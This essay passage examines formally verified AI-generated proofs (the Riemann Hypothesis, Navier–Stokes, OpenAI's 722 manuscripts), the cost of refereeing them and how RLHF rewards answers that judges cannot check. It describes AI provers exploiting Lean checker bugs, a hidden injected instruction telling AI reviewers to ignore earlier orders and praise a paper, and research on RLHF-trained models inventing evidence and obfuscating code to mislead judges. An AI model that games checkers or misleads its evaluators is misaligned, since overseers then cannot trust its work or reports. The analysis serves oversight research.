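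They soon mattered less, because a much shorter proof appeared. Alpöge had predicted in his note, a passage of which was reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions they had produced with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one the next day, and the tools found no errors. Sutherland's checks also went well.

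The shorter version has far fewer lines than Flyspeck's half million, though it can draw on everything already in Mathlib. Nobody had to judge whether Claude had cut the right 99.5%, because the kernel would have rejected the result if Claude had removed something necessary.

### The four lines a person has to read

Comparator can show that a theorem matches Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, but people have to decide whether that definition is right. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The definition fits on four lines:

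```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line names a proposition. The second begins "for every complex number s", and each bracket after that adds a condition. The zeta function must be zero at s. Also, s must not equal −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, which rules out the trivial zeros. (Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the excluded values are −2, −4, and so on.) Finally, s must not be 1. The last line is the conclusion, that the real part of s is 1/2.

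In Lean, every function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has a meaningless value at 1, where the actual zeta function has none. The condition that s is not 1 excludes that point. It is only a precaution, because Mathlib's value there is not zero.

As with the Kepler statement, a small slip could have made the theorem worthless. Suppose the third line had ℂ, the symbol for the complex numbers, instead of ℕ, the symbol for the natural numbers. Then n could be any complex number, and every s would equal −2(n + 1) with n = −s/2 − 1. No s would satisfy the condition, so the theorem would be true only because it applied to nothing, and anyone who knows Lean could prove it in a few lines.

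A reader also has to know what `riemannZeta` means, because it is defined elsewhere in the library. Mathlib makes this easier by including proofs that the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who understands these two theorems can skip the definition. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes, which would have been difficult with faulty definitions.

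The volunteers had yet another way to test the definition. By combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof, they derived Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. It says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

e^γ · n · ln(ln n)

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, just over the limit of about 19,237, which is why the inequality starts after that number. The statement contains no complex numbers and no zeta function, so someone who distrusted Mathlib's definition could read this one instead. This combined result passed a full Comparator run.

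Maier reports that people read the relevant Mathlib definitions and found that these state the classical hypothesis. The definition was also older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll published their paper in March 2025, about 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted the definition to suit the argument.

### How a Lean certificate can mislead

Many people have examined the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is true of few other theorems. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warned in a post about AI-generated proofs that a "Lean certificate" can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if AI wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. He said the proof might add axioms beyond the standard three or use malicious code to fool Lean, or the formal statement might contain a subtle error that lets the proof succeed on a technicality. He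 considered such an error a particular risk when AI also wrote the statement.

The first danger is that an AI system can exploit a bug in the checker without anyone intending to cheat. In 2025 a reader noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` and gave no warning. Listing the axioms the proofs used would have revealed this. Developers often train such systems by rewarding them for proofs that the checker accepts, so a model gets the same reward for exploiting a hole in the checker as for finding a valid proof.

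One faulty statement appeared in *MENTA v6*, which González (2025) announced in May 2025 as a formal proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. He described it as "verified without sorry". Within five minutes, another Lean user pointed to a line labelled in a Spanish comment as a stub, or stand-in, for the zeta function. A theorem about a stand-in establishes nothing about the zeta function itself, even if every step in its proof is valid.

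A correct certificate can also prove less than readers assume. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalised ChatGPT's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The disproof relies on a deep theorem whose own proof is more than 100 pages long. Buzzard looked at the code and found it showed only that the conjecture is false if the deep theorem holds. A full version, 1.2 million lines long, followed a month later. Lean accepted both versions, so a reader has to look at the assumptions to tell what each one proves.

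In the discussion Rute started, Boris Alexeev, who produced the full version at OpenAI, wrote that wrong statements are the biggest problem when nobody is trying to deceive. Timothy Chow added that the problem is worse for obscure results than for famous ones. A well-known conjecture can have one agreed formal statement for everyone to check against. For a lemma in the middle of a new paper, the referee has to work out whether the Lean and English versions mean the same thing. Chow thought this would be very hard for an average referee, even if the author is honest and helpful.

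### A file that took five minutes to check

When the statement uses only familiar concepts, the whole job can be quick. Buzzard describes a case from July 2026 in a post on his Xena Project blog, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). It concerned a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier. In a group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. Grothendieck wanted to know whether the same rule holds for group schemes, which are a more abstract kind of group.

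A colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page PDF and told him that OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample. Buzzard answered that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines long and written by Anthropic's model Fable. He scanned it to make sure it would not delete his files, then compiled it.

In less than five minutes, he confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it said a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled. Because the concepts came from Mathlib, he could trust that they meant what mathematicians mean by them. These checks were enough for him to know that the rule fails for a certain group scheme of order 4.

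Buzzard, as the judge, could refuse unclear work, and his refusal took up only four hours of the other side's time. Until recently, it would have taken up much more. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that a person needs days or even weeks to formalise a one-page textbook proof, even when all the necessary concepts are already in the computer.

His checks were lighter than those on the Riemann proof, which is reasonable for a file short enough to scan for tricks. He was also an expert in both Lean and the mathematics. Someone who didn't know what a group scheme was could have compiled the file just as easily, but would have had to take the first two points on trust.

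### Alessandro Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's attempt at the same problem appeared online. He had started work on it nearly 12 years earlier, in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford, and had written a 940-page draft without AI. His intended result covered a larger family of functions than Alpöge's. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, his former supervisor Brian Conrad had been reading the manuscript and sending comments for months. They planned to spend another year on it and have more specialists read it before any announcement.

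Alpöge's news changed their minds. Conrad told The Washington Post that Masullo would normally have had time to fix mistakes before showing the work to anyone, but that silence would have encouraged the belief that human creativity now needs AI. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on his blog and asked other mathematicians to check it. About eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. He did not describe the problems and took no position on whether the overall strategy was sound.

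One gap is visible in the draft itself. Masullo derives a formula linking the positions of the zeros to arithmetic data and means to deduce from it where the zeros can lie. On page 522, where this step belongs, he left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. In a Lean file, a gap like this would have been marked with `sorry`, which a text search would have found in seconds.

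The two cases are not a fair comparison, because Alpöge released a finished proof and Masullo's friends released a draft. It is also unclear whether Conrad already knew about the problems that readers found with AI. But the cases show the kind of work needed to check each format. Readers of the manuscript need to understand the subject, and months of expert reading had not produced a verdict. People who checked the Lean archive needed to know Lean, understand a short definition and have a lot of computing time.

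### What a formal proof offers an overseer

Checking a proof written in Lean is a lot like checking a multiplication, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. Such a reliable check is especially valuable when most claims are false. People claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. If one claim in 1,000 were right, a referee who accepted 1% of the wrong ones would accept about ten wrong proofs for each correct one.

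A formal proof requires an exact specification. Mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what the Riemann Hypothesis says, but nobody has a comparable definition of a safe plan or a helpful answer. A developer could choose a narrower goal, such as that a program never changes a file outside its own folder, and ask for a formal proof of that. The kernel could check the proof, but people would still have to judge whether meeting the goal makes the program safe, with all the usual weaknesses of human judgement.

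A formal proof also doesn't help people understand why a theorem is true. Maier wrote in November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Mathematicians hoped it contained ideas they could use elsewhere, but Understanding AI judged the original too long, too broad and too rough for anyone to tell whether it did.

To explain the proof, somebody has to turn it back into prose, which no kernel can check. Rubinstein has begun to do this with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The second version of his account, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Readers can miss errors in such texts. Buzzard once had Fable and ChatGPT write an exposition of some standard theory, read it through, and missed a false claim. A formalisation tool found the error and supplied an explicit counterexample.

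The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but awards it only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". No journal had yet published a complete account that people could read.

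## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts and the shortage of referees

On 8 September 2026, ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow obeying these equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have proved the two in which the answer is yes. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spins faster and faster as its core shrinks. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once for about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

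The written proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, several mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the result but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the text doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He and his colleagues trusted the result because the Lean code compiled.

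On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the kernel has checked only the Lean proof. The theorem is as secure as before, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper's 166 pages can't assume that any program has verified it.

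Mathematicians therefore widely believe the theorem, but it has not been officially accepted yet. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported in October that the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needs analysis and verification. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) applies the rule under which the *Annals of Mathematics* printed Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and under that rule somebody still has to referee the 166 pages. The journal considers computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems, but referees must check the human part "in the traditional manner", and an interested reader must be able to see that the code does what the authors claim.

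A second Navier–Stokes paper is even further from being verified. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* noted that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released.

### The release of 6 October

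On the day Hansen's study appeared, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model on GitHub. They cover algebra, geometry, number theory, theoretical computer science and other fields. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

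The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had broken the main argument of one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If an internal audit found them, OpenAI could have finished that audit before publishing.

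As of 29 November, the number of withdrawn manuscripts was still three, leaving 719. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts 162 machine-verified papers. These make up 22% of the manuscripts but 44% of the families, so they are probably roughly the same set as the 42% of main results with a Lean version. Press reports up to that date give no count of the results that outside mathematicians had confirmed by reading them.

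Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that includes only errors that somebody found and that OpenAI could not quickly fix. Andrew Sutherland, who later documented the checks on the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. That would help readers judge how far to trust the manuscripts.

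Few people have read much of the collection. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better than others at citing earlier work.

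### How many hours would referees need?

Nobody has measured how long it takes to referee these manuscripts. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) gives the only figure to start from, a rough estimate that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Suppose that one referee who already knows the field needs two full weeks, or 80 hours, per manuscript, and that a full-time year has 1,700 working hours. Suppose also that where a Lean proof exists, the referee only has to compare its statement with the English one, which takes four hours.

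| What the referees read | Referee-hours | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|
| All 719 remaining manuscripts | 57,520 | 34 |
| One manuscript for each of the 372 families | 29,760 | 17.5 |
| One for each of the 216 families without Lean, and only the statement for the other 156 | 17,904 | 10.5 |

Two referees per manuscript would double these figures, and one week of reading instead of two would roughly halve them. The estimate of four hours per Lean statement affects them much less. Buzzard needed under five minutes for a statement built from Mathlib's concepts, while DeMillo and Lipton say mathematicians are spending days on the definitions in OpenAI's release. Raising the estimate to two working days for each of the 156 statements would add only about 1,900 hours to the last row.

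At three hours per result, the model spent 1,116 hours on the 372 results. Refereeing them would take 29,760 hours, about 27 times as long. But the 1,116 hours exclude failed attempts. If each of the model's 4,000 attempts took three hours, it spent 12,000 hours in total, and refereeing would take only about two and a half times as long.

But OpenAI can buy more computers and run its attempts side by side, and nobody can add experts that way. If each mathematician can spare 100 hours a year for refereeing, the 372 families would use up a year of refereeing time from about 300 people. Those people would also have to work in the right fields, since a number theorist usually can't referee a paper on operator algebras.

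Reviewers could do some of the reading in less detail. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published in August, each with a manuscript and a Lean proof. It argues that a reviewer can usefully examine the evidence for a proof without reconstructing every line, as long as the reviewer reports which arguments they reconstructed and which results they took from the literature on trust. Such an audit takes less time than full refereeing but gives less assurance.

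### What experts found when they graded AI proofs

Earlier in 2026, Feng, Trinh, Bingham and colleagues reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they had tested a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 questions posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. An AI checker filtered the answers, and mathematicians then graded 200 of those that passed.

They judged 137 of the 200 candidates (68.5%) fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those (25% of all candidates) solved a misread version of the problem, often one that was much too easy. Only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and most of those problems already had published solutions.

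The AI checker had passed all these candidates, so its approval meant little on problems this hard. A Lean kernel would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs. But it could have accepted the other 50 if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings, and a person would still have had to notice them. The percentages don't apply to OpenAI's release, because the model is newer and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

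The First Proof challenge of February 2026 made the judges' job easier because they already knew the answer to each question. Mathematicians picked ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet published, and kept their proofs encrypted while entrants worked, so no model could have seen the answers in training. OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs had a week to try the questions (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

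The organisers had a proof for each of the ten questions, but that didn't settle whether a different proof was right, so somebody still had to read the entries. No panel graded them all in that first round. The organisers released their proofs with comments on some AI attempts, and other specialists read what the companies had posted. OpenAI at first thought that six of its ten answers were probably correct, but changed its mind about one of them after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. Google asked outside experts about its own entries. A majority judged six of the ten correct, but the experts disagreed about one of those six.

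### Does a proof need readers?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, look for holes, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work, and a theorem that survives all this is probably right. The three were arguing against a movement to prove computer programs correct by machine. They said nobody would read such long, dull proofs, so the proofs could never earn the same trust. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) notes that many people consider the success of proof assistants a refutation of their argument.

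DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026 in response to OpenAI's release. They call the release "industrial pollution" and say that a machine-made proof nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all". They make three main objections.

One is about definitions. In 1750 Leonhard Euler observed that in a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and argument to settle which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton fear that a model which slightly misreads a problem will produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement, as happened with the 50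 misread Erdős problems.

This is a good reason to have people read the definitions, but it doesn't show that they have to read the proofs. They can read four lines of Lean about the Riemann Hypothesis without looking at the other 17 million. DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that a formal prover will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because mathematicians never stop refining the definitions. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had already disproved this.

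Their second objection is that the checker is also software. They report that over the summer of 2026, AI tools got false axioms past the commands people use to audit Lean proofs. The kernel also accepted an AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The independent kernel nanoda missed the error too, because it had the same flaw. Agreement between separately written kernels is weaker evidence than it looks if they can share a bug. This matters for the Riemann proof, because nanoda was one of the four extra kernels that later accepted it.

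DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one false lemma in a shared library is enough to prove anything, so an error could spread to every result that depends on it. Human mathematics runs a similar risk, since people build on published theorems without rereading the proofs. But when programmers fix a bug in a proof-checking kernel, they can rerun it on every stored proof and see which ones fail, while nobody can send the whole printed literature back to its referees. DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to say that a reader must also trust the reasoning of the model that wrote a proof, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how it was found.

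The third objection is about usefulness. DeMillo and Lipton ask what good it does to know that a proof exists, even if the definitions are right and the kernel is sound, when nobody can learn a new technique from it. They challenge AI companies to pick one interesting result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody who can answer questions from the audience. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts, so giving a talk would not certify the result, but a poor talk would damage the speaker's reputation.

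Mathematicians who learned little from the Navier–Stokes proof would probably agree with much of this. But the challenge tests whether the speaker understands the proof, and Alpöge's case showed that somebody can have a correct proof without understanding it. DeMillo and Lipton complain that a verified proof carries only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", but people supervising an AI system often lack that bit.

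Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He wouldn't say he *knows* such a result until he had studied the proof and convinced himself. Few mathematicians could meet that standard for every theorem they use.

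A committee of five physicists has already accepted a proof that it could not fully follow. In October OpenAI announced that its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked whether the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the actual problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not released that text, so the usual social process of checking a proof could not begin.

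The committee's approach would save referees a lot of time, but only on results with a Lean version. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had none, and the 1979 argument still holds for those. Until somebody formalises them, people can check them only by reading them or getting a machine to help.

### AI models as referees

A model can read a manuscript in minutes, but a person then has to decide whether to believe its verdict. Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in the release, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". A general verdict like that doesn't help much, because someone has to referee the paper to check it.

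A specific objection is far easier to check than a whole paper. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and all five were real. If someone shows him why a lemma fails for n = 2, he can confirm it in a few minutes. At ten minutes each, checking one objection to every manuscript still in OpenAI's release would take about 120 hours, while refereeing them all would take 57,520 hours. But Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, so he can't say what share of the faulty papers it failed to flag. The later section on critiques covers experiments with this kind of help from critiques.

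Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a larger test in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from mathematical preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and search for explicit counterexamples to them. They then had each counterexample verified and graded by how much damage it did.

| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
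|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| A literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks errors probably fell because authors now run their drafts through an AI model and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this. In more than a quarter of papers from the later period, authors acknowledged some use of AI.

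His other explanation is that some of the newer papers contain arguments that AI wrote, and a model may be worse at spotting errors in those. The papers would then look cleaner without being any more correct. The figures can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows how many errors the model missed in either period. Researchers could find out by having experts referee a random sample of the papers in which the model found no errors.

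The second group is also small. Its 1.5% rate comes from two papers out of 137, while the 5.9% rate comes from 39 out of 656. If the true rate had stayed at 5.9%, we would expect about eight papers in the second group to have major errors, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 1%. The fall is probably not just luck, but its size is uncertain.

A search for counterexamples to a theorem also can't reveal a flawed proof if the theorem is true, as with Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. A reader who reuses the method of such a proof could reach a false conclusion.

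An author can also try to influence an AI referee. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper containing hidden text instructing any AI reviewer to ignore its earlier orders and give a favourable review. The text was tiny and the same colour as the graph it was placed in, so a person would hardly see it. The publisher retracted the paper after a reader, Nick Brown, found the instruction.

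Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer authors an AI check when they submit a paper, and ask referees to examine any concrete objections the AI raises. A hidden instruction might stop the model from reporting a flaw, but a referee who checked a false counterexample would still reject it. Referees would spend their time on the specific problems the model found, though they would still have to decide how much of the rest to read.

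## Training a model on the approval of people who cannot check its answers

A referee who mistakenly approves a wrong proof lets one error into print, but a model trained on such mistaken approvals learns to produce more answers like the ones that were approved. Developers usually train models on people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From votes to a reward

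RLHF starts with pairs of answers. The model answers the same request twice, and a person picks the better answer. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. It gives every answer a score r, such that the odds of people preferring answer A to answer B are

e^(r_A − r_B)

This is the Elo formula in different units. The developer then has the first model write new answers, scores them with the reward model instead of asking people to score them, and adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

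If this goes too far, the model drifts into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model. Call the strength of the penalty β. If training runs until there is nothing left to gain, the odds that the model writes A rather than B are its original odds multiplied by

(odds that people prefer A to B)^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the original model wrote both equally often. With β = 1, the trained model writes the wrong answer 60% of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it writes the wrong answer 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this limit but shifts the model in the same direction, so a slight preference among the judges can produce a strong tendency in the model.

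The effect of judges' mistakes on training depends on whether the mistakes form a pattern. If tired judges sometimes click the wrong button, their mistakes favour no particular kind of answer and largely cancel out. But if many judges trust confident prose, the reward model learns to score it highly, because that predicts their votes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied training with an AI model as the judge and found that patterned errors are the ones that carry over to the trained model. The judge had wrongly rejected correct answers, and the trained model learned to refuse. Using a panel of judges did not remove the problem.

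In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

### Selecting for hidden errors

The simplest way to train a model on approval is to have it imitate only the answers that judges approve. Suppose judges approve 95% of correct answers, 20% of visibly wrong answers and 80% of answers with hidden errors.

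| Answers | Correct | Visibly wrong | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, everything the model writes | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Easy task, approved answers only | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| Hard task, everything the model writes | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Hard task, approved answers only | 18% | 19% | 62% |

Out of 1,000 answers to the hard task, the judges approve 95 correct ones, 100 visibly wrong ones and 320 with hidden errors. The first section showed that approval is weaker evidence of correctness on a hard task. Here the model is also trained on the approved answers. If it learns to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions, the judges will approve 71% of its answers, up from 52%, but only 18% will be correct, up from 10%.

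The judges' false-positive rate also rises, from 47% to 66%, although they are just as careful as before. Training has removed many of the wrong answers they could spot, so the remaining ones are harder to detect.

This example is more favourable than it looks, because the judges still accept correct answers more often than hidden errors (95% against 80%). Because of that gap, correct answers would become as common as hidden errors after about eight rounds if the developer repeated the filtering. But optimisation can also produce new kinds of wrong answer. If judges accept one of these 97% of the time, every further round makes it more common relative to correct answers.

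### What Wen and colleagues measured

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and Llama-2-7B dates from 2023.

In the reading task, the model got a question about a long passage, with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The answer treated as correct came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

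The researchers trained two reward models for the reading task, one on people's verdicts on arguments from that task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Judges in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this crude reward and a judge's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two judges' verdicts.

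Real people then judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more money for a correct verdict than for a wrong one.

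| | Reading, reward from the same task | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The researchers measured false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges faced the same questions each time.

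The reading model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical. After training, it invented quotations containing statistics, and one judge wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. It also no longer drifted from arguing for answer A into defending B, a mistake that had been easy to catch.

The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Judges then relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the judge's first test.

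The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025) raised a serious criticism of the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had set out to build on it when they noticed that their retrained reading model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the original code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) and didn't give the reward model any of the story. GPT-4o estimated that in 86–88% of cases the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

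The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Training could only make the model's arguments sound more convincing. On questions with two options, the model scored about 52% before training and 50% after, so it was close to chance both times.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. Its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition it was not exploiting the reward. That definition is rather narrow, since a model that wins more approval at the same accuracy is also a problem.

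Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the other reading setup or the programming runs. The code for the programming runs also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues expect these limits to have exaggerated Wen and colleagues' programming results, but they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

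Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since real judges lack the time to check long texts. However, their paper doesn't mention this and presents the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. The critics are right that the reading result is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It does show what approval rewards when neither the model nor the reward can determine the truth. The most interesting case for oversight is a model that can read the whole story and a judge who can't, which neither team tested.

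Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, argue more generally in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) that many studies of misbehaving models need better evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

### More time, better judges, a better reward

The time limits surely made the judges worse. A passage of 5,000 tokens has perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read, and the judges had three. People without a time limit could answer the same questions, so longer sessions would probably have cut the error rates. But the limits were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the rise in errors after training on their own. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. We don't know whether the rise would shrink if the judges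 had an hour.

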